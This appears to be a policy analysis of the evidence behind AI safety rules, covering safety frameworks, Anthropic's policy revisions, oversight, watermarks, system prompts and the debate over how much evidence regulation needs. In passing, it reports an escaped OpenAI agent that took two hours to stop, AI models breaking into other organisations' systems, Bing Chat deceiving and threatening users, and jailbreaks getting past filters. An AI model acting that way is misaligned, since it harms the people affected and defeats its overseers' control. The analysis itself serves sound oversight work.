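| What the framework should contain | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | 10% at most |
| Proof that those safeguards meet the company's thresholds | 25% |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% |
| Proof that security measures meet the company's thresholds | 50% |
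| Reasons why safeguards that meet the thresholds would keep the remaining risk acceptable | 50% |

No company had set a target such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%, or said how likely a severe harm would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable. Amazon scored 50% for proof about security because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. OpenAI and G42, the two companies that mentioned outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, left it optional.

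Some companies set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives several examples. Magic's threshold was a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Meta's included finding vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more on average. An early OpenAI framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of someone carrying out important hacking tasks, but the company later removed this figure. A risk modeller could use such numbers to estimate how much harm a model might add. Estimating how much of that harm would remain after safeguards would also require a number for the safeguards' effectiveness, which the frameworks didn't provide.

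A company with a low score may still have evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in companies' frameworks and left out research papers, so Anthropic got no credit for its published classifier tests. They also didn't assess whether a promised process was any good or whether the company followed it. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a more detailed document, without making its models safer. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

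The scores are also out of date for at least one company. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic released a new one in February 2026.

### Simulating a rule

When researchers have no measurements of a rule's effect, they can simulate it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the organisations' decisions. The researchers tested what would happen if the evaluator kept secret its test questions and the weight it gave each skill. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a company's score and its customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few.

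The mixed result is a useful hypothesis because it came from interactions between the simulated organisations, and an evaluator might not have thought of it. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the structure they chose for the simulation partly defines outcomes such as the gap between scores and satisfaction, and they don't present the result as a prediction.

Using the same simulation to test a safety requirement could easily be circular. The researchers programmed it so that a company that spends more on safety has a lower chance of an incident. If a simulated law made companies spend more and incidents fell, the result would follow from that assumption and would not be evidence of whether such spending works in real companies.

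The ransomware model at the start of this section has the same limitation. The filter's savings of $32 million a year came from the assumption that it would cut the chance of a successful attack from 6% to 5%. A researcher could rerun the model with different values to learn how much the result depends on that assumption, but would still have to test the filter against people trying to get past it to find out whether it works.

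## Requirements that are still untested guesses

Many AI safety requirements rest on assumptions as uncertain as the filter's effect in the ransomware model. Critics often say there is "no evidence" for such a requirement, which could mean that nobody has tested it, that a test was inconclusive, that a test showed it doesn't work, or that nobody can currently test it.

On November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. It is untested, because nobody has had time to find out whether 14 days is better than seven or thirty. The table lists it with examples of the other three conditions.

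| Condition | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Test it |
| Tested without a clear result | Controlling a chatbot through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question | Run a larger or better test |
| Tested and found not to work | Adding false information about biological threats to training data | Choose another safeguard, unless someone improves this one |
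| Impossible to test at present | Whether SB 53 makes a catastrophe less likely | Test the steps that lead to a catastrophe |

Whether a requirement can be tested depends on what people want to know about it. Researchers can't yet measure whether SB 53 prevents catastrophes, but they could find out whether developers added safeguards because of it.

### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

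Suppose a legislator thinks a requirement has a 50% chance of working. If nobody tests it, the chance stays at 50%. If researchers test it and find no statistically significant effect, the chance should fall, and how far depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there:

chance that it works after such a result = *p* × (1 − power) ÷ [*p* × (1 − power) + (1 − *p*) × 0.95]

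Here *p* is the chance, before the test, that the requirement works, and 0.95 is how often a useless requirement produces no significant result. If a test had the same power as the laboratory trial with novices, about 36%, a nonsignificant result would lower the legislator's estimate only from 50% to 40%. With 90% power, the same result would lower it to about 10%.

When a study estimates that a rule has no effect, readers can usually tell from the confidence interval whether the rule is ineffective or the study was too imprecise. If the interval runs from a 50% reduction in harm to a 50% increase, the study provides very little information about the rule. If it runs from a 2% reduction to a 2% increase, the rule almost certainly has too little effect to be worthwhile.

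### Karnofsky's case for guessing early

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should adopt safety commitments before they can justify them properly, and then keep revising them.

He started with how older industries manage risk. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a few well-defined accidents that could damage a reactor's core. Drug companies run trials that measure specific effects on health. AI developers face a much wider and vaguer set of possible harms. To manage the risk of biological weapons alone, a developer would need to know which steps of making a weapon AI can help with, whom it would help and by how much, and whether its safeguards would stop those people. The developer may not get solid answers until dangerous systems exist, when the risk may already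 be high.

Karnofsky thought that mature risk management could take decades to develop, as it did in other industries. He found it unrealistic to either halt AI development or leave it unregulated for that long. He proposed that companies develop the "if-then" commitments in their safety frameworks the way they develop software, by releasing a basic version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it.

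Karnofsky accepted that such commitments would often be vague and poorly justified. He suggested that critics focus less on these flaws and more on how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them. He wanted policymakers to encourage this revision instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that fail often and visibly. A company that deploys a filter soon learns how many harmless requests it blocks and how long attackers take to get past it. The comparison with software is weaker for rare disasters. Users complain about a bad chatbot within days, but years may pass without an incident whether a company's commitment on biological weapons is excellent or useless, so the company could revise it many times without learning whether it works.

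### What can go wrong

Early guesses can become law before anyone has tested them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. California then passed a law requiring large developers to describe their capability thresholds in a framework. Five months after Governor Newsom signed it, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

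SB 53 avoids the worst version of this problem because the legislature fixed only the format of the guess, and developers can still change their thresholds. Other proposals might fix more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offered "an early outline" of a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He presented the company's recent voluntary steps as a start on following the outline. If a legislature copied the 14-day wait into law, changing the number would take another vote.

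A commitment's wording can also hide how tentative it is. Anthropic described an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Many readers thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

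Finally, a company that can revise its commitments can also weaken them. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether it loosened a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become expensive.

### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good test of Karnofsky's proposal because the company has revised it often and explained most of the changes. The July 2026 edition lists eight revisions in under three years. Karnofsky also led the work on the February 2026 rewrite, according to Williams and Freund. The table gives some of the changes.

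| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before a full assessment | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders | Misuse by large numbers of people is likelier to come from a jailbreak than from theft | Looser |
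| February 2026 | No promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate; new reports on overall risk every three to six months | A careful developer that paused might let careless ones set the pace | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps oversee the company may request outside review of risk reports | None given | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely | Looser |

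The policy does well on Karnofsky's first standard, how often it is revised, but has a mixed record on his second, whether the company answers its open questions. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI that automates AI research several times and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some of the February rewrite reflects experience. Anthropic says that it developed better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse because of the old policy, and that the policy's stricter safeguards proved feasible. Though self-reported, this is evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a developer does. Anthropic also learned that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk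 was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company dropped its promise to pause because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This reasoning is plausible, but it isn't based on a finding about Anthropic's safeguards, and the policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore replaced one untested guess, that a promise to pause makes the world safer, with another, that pausing alone could make it more dangerous.

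Critics saw the change as a retreat. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed some requirements when they were inconvenient. The insider exclusion was at least awkwardly timed, since Anthropic adopted it the same month it first put its stricter safeguards into effect.

Williams and Freund were also negative about the rewrite at first. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause. They also thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so severe. On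 balance, they preferred an honest description of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused anyway. Scripps News reports that it stopped general releases of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks to make time for staffing and technical changes. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. So the company could pause without having promised to, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the old promise would have led to an earlier or longer pause.

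If companies stated in advance what finding would lead them to change each commitment, and in which direction, it would be easier to tell whether a later change reflected learning or weakening. Anthropic did this to some extent in its footnote about competitors, but it rewrote the policy instead of invoking the footnote, so outsiders had no agreed condition to check.

### How documents mark their own uncertainty

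Official guidance often shows how binding a rule is but not how strong the evidence for it is. When NIST changed its advice on periodic password changes from "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT", it made the rule mandatory, but readers couldn't tell from the new wording whether the evidence had improved. Statutes have the same limitation, since they use "shall" for both well-supported duties and pure guesses.

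The EU's AI Act is a little clearer about the uncertainty of its threshold for general-purpose models. A model above the threshold is only "presumed" to have the capabilities that concern legislators, and the provider can argue that its model is an exception. However, the Act doesn't give a level of confidence for this guess.

Some companies are more open about their uncertainty. Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory" and said it expected the framework to change significantly, which Karnofsky noted with approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states how confident the company is in each of its main claims. For example, it rates catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A percentage would be clearer, because one reader may take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%.

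Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a red-teaming goal the company set in February, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 and put its confidence at "moderate". In October it reported success, after comparing an automated system with the reward programme's results. The company judged the comparison itself, but it had said beforehand how it would measure success and what would count as failure.

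Many medical guidelines give each recommendation two labels, one for how strongly doctors should follow it and one for how certain the evidence is. A doctor can then see when a recommendation is strong even though the evidence is weak, perhaps because the treatment is cheap and the disease is deadly. AI regulators could label each requirement the same way.

### Human oversight of automated decisions

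The AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a design that lets people oversee them. The idea is that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. But a person can also overrule the machine when it is right:

errors after review = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer reduces them to about 40. If a better system makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer increases them to about 16. A review requirement that reduces errors in today's systems could therefore add errors when the systems improve.

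Reviewers may also correct few errors. In experiments, pilots and doctors tended to accept a computer's advice even when it was wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. The experiments weaken the case for a rule that only requires a person to be involved, but they don't show that oversight is useless when reviewers have enough time, information and authority. Oversight may also be worthwhile if reviewers make several trivial decisions worse but catch one disastrous error.

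How quickly people can stop a system also matters when it acts on its own. According to California's lawsuit over the September incident at OpenAI, the company detected its escaped agent within minutes, but human reviewers took another two hours to stop the run.

Regulators could test an oversight requirement cheaply by slipping cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work. The test would show how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones.

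### Computing-power thresholds

A computing threshold isn't a safeguard. It determines which models the other requirements cover. Legislators use it because developers can calculate the computing needed before they train a model, whereas they can measure its capabilities only afterwards. A common rough formula is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (pieces of words) takes about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^25, which is the EU's threshold.

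Compute thresholds are reasonable in principle because more computing generally makes a model more capable, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to make a model dangerous. The tenfold difference between the two thresholds suggests how much guesswork went into them. Any fixed number also goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which training thresholds don't count.

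Researchers can test how well a threshold selects models even though they can't test its effect on catastrophes. They could take all the models that evaluators have found to have a dangerous capability and count how many are above the threshold. If 18 of 20 were, the threshold would miss 10% of the dangerous models. They would also need to count the harmless models above it, because developers and regulators spend effort on those for no benefit. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, so it could use the results.

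### Labels and watermarks

The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. Providers can mark text with a statistical watermark. As the model writes, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as favoured, and the model chooses those words slightly more often. A reader doesn't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured words.

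Suppose that 65% of the words in marked text are favoured, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A 200-word passage would then contain about 130 favoured words if it is marked and about 100 if it is not. A detector that flags passages with at least 120 would catch about 94% of marked passages and wrongly flag about 0.3% of ordinary ones. If someone rewords half of a marked passage, the expected number falls to 115, and the detector would catch only about a quarter of such passages.

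Watermarks can work well, but only against people who don't try to remove them. People who want to deceive others have the most reason to try, and someone who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermark off.

Even a watermark that stays detectable reduces deception only if platforms check for it and show a label, and the label makes people more careful. Tests of watermark detectors don't measure either condition. Labels might also make people trust unlabelled fakes more. Researchers could show people the same mixture of real and generated material, randomly choose who sees labels, and count how many false claims each group believes. The test should leave some of the generated material unlabelled, to match real conditions.

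### Protecting model weights

The theoretical case for protecting model weights is strong, because a thief could use the model without its filters. How much this protection reduces risk depends on the harm. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, it reasoned that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people dangerous biological help. Weight security may matter more against a hostile state that wants the model for itself.

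The best relevant evidence is Woods and Seymour's ranking of ordinary security controls. The studies behind it didn't involve theft of model weights, and most of the attackers in them were less capable than a state.

Nobody can test protection against the strongest attackers yet, because nobody can build it. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In February, Anthropic moved the next level down, which RAND designed to stop theft by state-level attackers, from its own future commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

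Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has since set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues could have given an attacker access to the weights and how many similar ones remain. A more informative test would be to pay outside experts to steal a dummy file from the same systems and report how long it took them. The experts couldn't bribe or threaten staff as a foreign intelligence service might, so the result would mainly apply to attacks by criminals.

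### Rules on system prompts

A system prompt might tell a chatbot to avoid content about real public figures. If a user then asks for an essay on Taylor Swift, the model should refuse, because developers train models to put the system prompt ahead of the user's request. Regulators find system prompts attractive because anyone can read them and developers can change them without retraining the model.

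In *Prompt Governance*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) compared this hope with the research. They searched for papers from 2022 to 2025, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers on text-only models, and recorded each paper's claims about what standing instructions can or can't achieve. They also examined how system prompts are treated in a US executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government and in the EU's Code of Practice.

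In some of the papers, instructions that spelled out values made unsafe answers less common, reduced bias or got a model to follow a company's rules. In others, models didn't reliably behave as instructed, followed built-in values such as helpfulness more consistently than values users had defined, or became more biased because of the prompt. Several papers reported that people who write prompts still rely largely on trial and error. Neumann and colleagues concluded that policies often assume stable control over a model's behaviour, that the technical evidence doesn't consistently support this assumption, and that it could create a "false sense of control".

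The review collected claims and did not estimate an average effect size, so it shows that the evidence on system prompts is inconsistent, but not that they fail. The papers also covered different models and tasks, and a prompt may work well for one task and badly for another.

A rule that requires developers to disclose their system prompts relies on weaker assumptions than a rule about what the prompts must contain. A disclosed prompt can show what the developer intended even if the model doesn't always obey. But it may soon be out of date, because developers can change their prompts quickly. It may also be incomplete, since the model's maker, the company that builds an application on the model and the user can each add instructions that the others can't fully see.

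A rule about a prompt's content is among the easiest AI requirements to test. If an instruction is supposed to cut the share of unacceptable answers from 10% to 5%, a tester needs about 430 requests with the instruction and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester could repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model, and add requests from people trying to get around the instruction.

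### Grading the evidence

The following scale is this text's own. It grades the evidence that a requirement reduces harm, and not how important the requirement is:

- **Harm measured in AI:** researchers have compared harm from AI with and without the requirement.
- **Harm measured elsewhere:** they have done so for a similar requirement in another field.
- **Safeguard tested:** they have tested the safeguard, or an assumption it depends on, but not the effect of requiring it.
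- **Mechanism or opinion only:** there is a reasonable account of how the requirement would help, or experts support it.
- **Evidence against:** a test that could have detected a useful effect found none, or found that the measure did harm.

| Requirement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by an assigned auditor with independent pay | Harm measured elsewhere | Pollution fell in Gujarat's trial, where a regulator could punish violations |
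| Audits by an auditor the developer hires | Mechanism or opinion only | Gujarat's trial had no group of factories without audits |
| Filters against dangerous requests | Safeguard tested | They block most attacks in tests, but experts eventually get past them |
| Removing hazardous material from training data | Safeguard tested | It worked in small models, for precise facts |
| Human oversight of automated decisions | Safeguard tested, mixed results | People often accept a computer's mistakes |
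| Labels and watermarks | Safeguard tested | Software can detect intact marks, but rewording removes them |
| Protection of model weights | Safeguard tested | Some controls go with fewer losses at ordinary companies |
| Rules on the content of system prompts | Safeguard tested, mixed results | Studies disagree about how reliably models obey |
| Safety frameworks | Mechanism or opinion only | Anthropic credits its framework with better classifiers, but nobody has compared harm |
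| Incident reporting | Mechanism or opinion only | Experts favour it, but it helps only if someone acts on the reports |
| Computing-power thresholds | Mechanism or opinion only | Computing is a rough guide to capability, and nobody knows where danger begins |
| Making a model forget dangerous knowledge, as the only protection for open weights | Evidence against | Attackers can undo it with fewer than 100 training examples |

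None of these requirements gets the top grade. The last row is a possible rule rather than a current one, but it shows that the scale can give a measure an unfavorable grade.

The grades don't form a simple ranking. Gujarat's trial measured actual harm, but a legislator might still learn more about AI misuse from a good test of a filter than from a trial on factory emissions. "Evidence against" can also be more useful than "mechanism or opinion only", because a legislature can use it to decide which requirements to leave out.

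A grade applies to a particular version of a requirement. Audits get two grades depending on who chooses and pays the auditor, and human oversight might get a higher grade if a rule specified how much time reviewers must have for each case. Some grades could change soon, because a regulator could test a rule on system prompts in a few days and check a computing threshold against existing evaluations in a few weeks. Audits will take longer to test, since the first ones in Illinois won't begin until 2028.

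## How much evidence to demand before making a rule

Nobody has yet shown that a current AI safety requirement reduces harm from AI. Legislatures would pass nothing if they insisted on such proof, but they would pass many useless rules if they accepted any plausible idea. How much evidence to require became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. Several of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of the catastrophes the bill addressed. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements like these and replies to them in detail.

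### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting has four premises, though its supporters rarely state them all together:

1. Rules have costs, whether or not they reduce harm.
2. A wrong rule is hard to remove.
3. Better evidence is on its way.
4. Little harm will happen in the meantime.

Martin Casado, a partner at the technology investment firm a16z, bases his argument mostly on the drawbacks of regulation and the lack of harm from AI so far. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argues that regulators should leave existing law alone until they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Otherwise, he thinks, they will waste effort on rules that fail, as past attempts to put back doors into encryption did. According to the notes for the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, regulatory uncertainty has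 already reduced open-source releases, given large companies an advantage over start-ups, and caused a shift towards Chinese models.

Casado also lists false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been in use for years, and he sees minimal effects on security threats. Deepfakes were supposed to distort the 2024 presidential election, and he knows of no meaningful example. He argues that delaying AI itself would also do harm, because it already drives more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors.

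The worry about removing rules is clearest in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect controls on dangerous AI to escalate because competitors match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

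Seventeen researchers took a more moderate position in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote. They wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". They also described how better evidence might be obtained, through research on marginal risk and a blueprint that matches possible conditions in society to policy responses.

### What a delay is worth

Whether waiting makes sense depends heavily on how soon the evidence arrives and whether a legislature can remove a rule that fails. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year. There is a 40% chance that it works, in which case it prevents $30 million of harm a year, and otherwise it prevents none. Over ten years, if good evidence arrives after *T* years, the expected net benefits are:

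wait for the evidence = *p* × (*B* − *C*) × (10 − *T*)

adopt now, permanently = (*p* × *B* − *C*) × 10

adopt now, remove if it fails = (*p* × *B* − *C*) × *T* + *p* × (*B* − *C*) × (10 − *T*)

Here *p* is the chance that the rule works, *B* is the yearly harm it prevents if it works, and *C* is its yearly cost. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| When good evidence arrives | Wait for it | Adopt now, permanently | Adopt now, remove if it fails |
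|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 72 | 20 | 74 |
| After 5 years | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| After 8 years | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| Not within 10 years | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After 1 year, but only if the rule is in force | 0 | 20 | 74 |

If the rule is permanent, waiting is better as long as the evidence arrives within seven and a half years. If the legislature can repeal it, adopting it now is always at least slightly better, because the rule is worth $2 million a year on current odds.

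When only adopting the rule can produce the evidence, waiting won't provide any, so it can make sense to adopt a rule that will probably fail. With a 30% chance of success, the rule would lose $1 million on average in its first year, but the legislature would learn whether to keep it, and the expected gain over ten years would be $53 million.

The example assumes that the yearly harm is steady and that nothing irreversible happens. Environmental economists have studied how irreversibility changes the decision. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes earlier work on two kinds. Money spent on complying with a rule can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage done in the meantime can't be undone, which favours acting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) adds that waiting can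 be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could suddenly pass a tipping point.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to technologies such as AI. In its model, people can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may do lasting damage, or by holding it at its current scale while time passes, which delays the benefits. The company that controls the technology may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may scale up by each date and revising the cap as information comes in.

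The model contains no data on AI, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Casado wants legislators to wait, but not companies, which would keep scaling up their AI systems. In the model, that is learning by doing, which risks irreversible harm. Anyone who says that waiting does little harm should therefore say what the companies will be doing in the meantime.

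### The reply

Casper and colleagues' main objection is that the available evidence is skewed by the people who produce it. AI companies know the most about their own systems and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived or threatened users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because an opponent could use the documents in court. And researchers tend to study what they can measure easily, such as openly hateful answers, and neglect subtler bias.

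*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some time received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. This shows how common these ties are, but not how much they change research findings.

Another objection is that some harms can't be observed safely in advance. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, says that ideally we will never have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will happen. A good record can also reassure people too much. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues write that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28% per flight.

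Casper and colleagues argue that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 a scientist who opposed climate policy called the science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. A general note about unlisted affiliations, added later, did not name them.

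The history is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong. Hiscott points out that the comparison with tobacco is limited because some leaders of AI companies publicize the risks of their own products, perhaps, she suggests, to persuade regulators to rely on them. A fairer way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic is to ask what evidence would be enough. The article in Transformer proposes this test and says that anyone who refuses to name a concrete trigger for action may just want to prevent regulation.

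### Which premises hold

Both sides say little about how much rules cost. a16z's list of costs has no figures. Kapoor and Narayanan give a better example, encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible, so strict and lasting controls could have been very expensive. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that restrictions can be costly. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it, such as by requiring documents and assessments. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is also a reason to adopt process rules. They call the burden of registering large models "practically negligible", but they don't measure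 it either.

Wrong rules can be removed, but often slowly. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the encryption controls. Compulsory password changes lasted for decades, even though no statute protected them. The premise that wrong rules persist is therefore about half right, and a legislature can make it less true by writing the law differently.

How long it takes to get evidence depends on the question. The UK's AI Security Institute can find out within weeks how long a filter withstands expert attack, but counting catastrophes won't show within decades whether a law has made them rarer. Casper and colleagues' points about secrecy matter most here, because regulators won't get the evidence that companies hold but don't publish just by waiting for it.

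The case for waiting assumes that little harm will happen in the meantime. Of its premises, this one has weakened most since December 2024, when Casado could say that the discussion of AI's added risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Since then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents were far from causing mass casualties, and the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for the control of AI agents than for biological weapons, although a mistake about biological weapons could be much worse.

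### A standard that varies with the rule

None of this supports a single standard of proof for every rule. If no better evidence will arrive, a rule is worth adopting when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *B*

With the figures above, a rule that costs $10 million a year must have more than a 33% chance of working to be worth its cost. A reporting duty that costs $1 million and could prevent the same harm needs only about a 3% chance, while a ban that costs $25 million needs 83%.

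*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends something similar for assessing individual AI systems. Assessors should justify the amount of evidence they require by how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it is reversible and what the alternatives are. Where possible, they should set the standard before testing begins. If the evidence leaves several possibilities open, they should ask whether the same decision would be right under all of them.

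Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the formula because it requires a probability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong.

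Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers among the policies that would help in any case, and they call for "evidence-seeking policies". Casper and colleagues want nearly the same policies. The two groups' differing premises about cost and delay mostly concern rules that restrict what companies may build or release.

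### Policy that produces evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article on evidence-based policy, was one of its lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that a field as young as AI could not rely on the randomised trials that are preferred in medicine, and that policymakers should also use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies.

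Bommasani and colleagues also recommended "evidence-generating policy", which would produce better evidence for later decisions. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and pre-release tests. Outside evaluators would get legal protection, staff could report dangers without retaliation, and a reporting system would collect harms that appear after release. The thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers could be revised, including what they measure. Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices can last, as they did in the design of the internet. This is a reason both to avoid bad rules and to avoid leaving the early choices entirely to companies.

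Three months later California passed SB 53, which put several of these ideas into law. The state had previously asked for evidence before making a rule, and the new rules might produce some.

### What evidence regulators receive

In the United States, federal agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what evidence these comments contain. They collected 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the citations, and it found 81% to 90% of them in a sample that people had checked.

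A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter relied on them significantly more than the others.

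Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several types made 55% of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

These results are evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Companies can also influence officials through lobbying and testimony. Tran and colleagues call the low number of citations "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates for a position. The number is weaker evidence than that, because a company that describes its own operations may have nothing to cite, and a cited website may hold a serious technical report.

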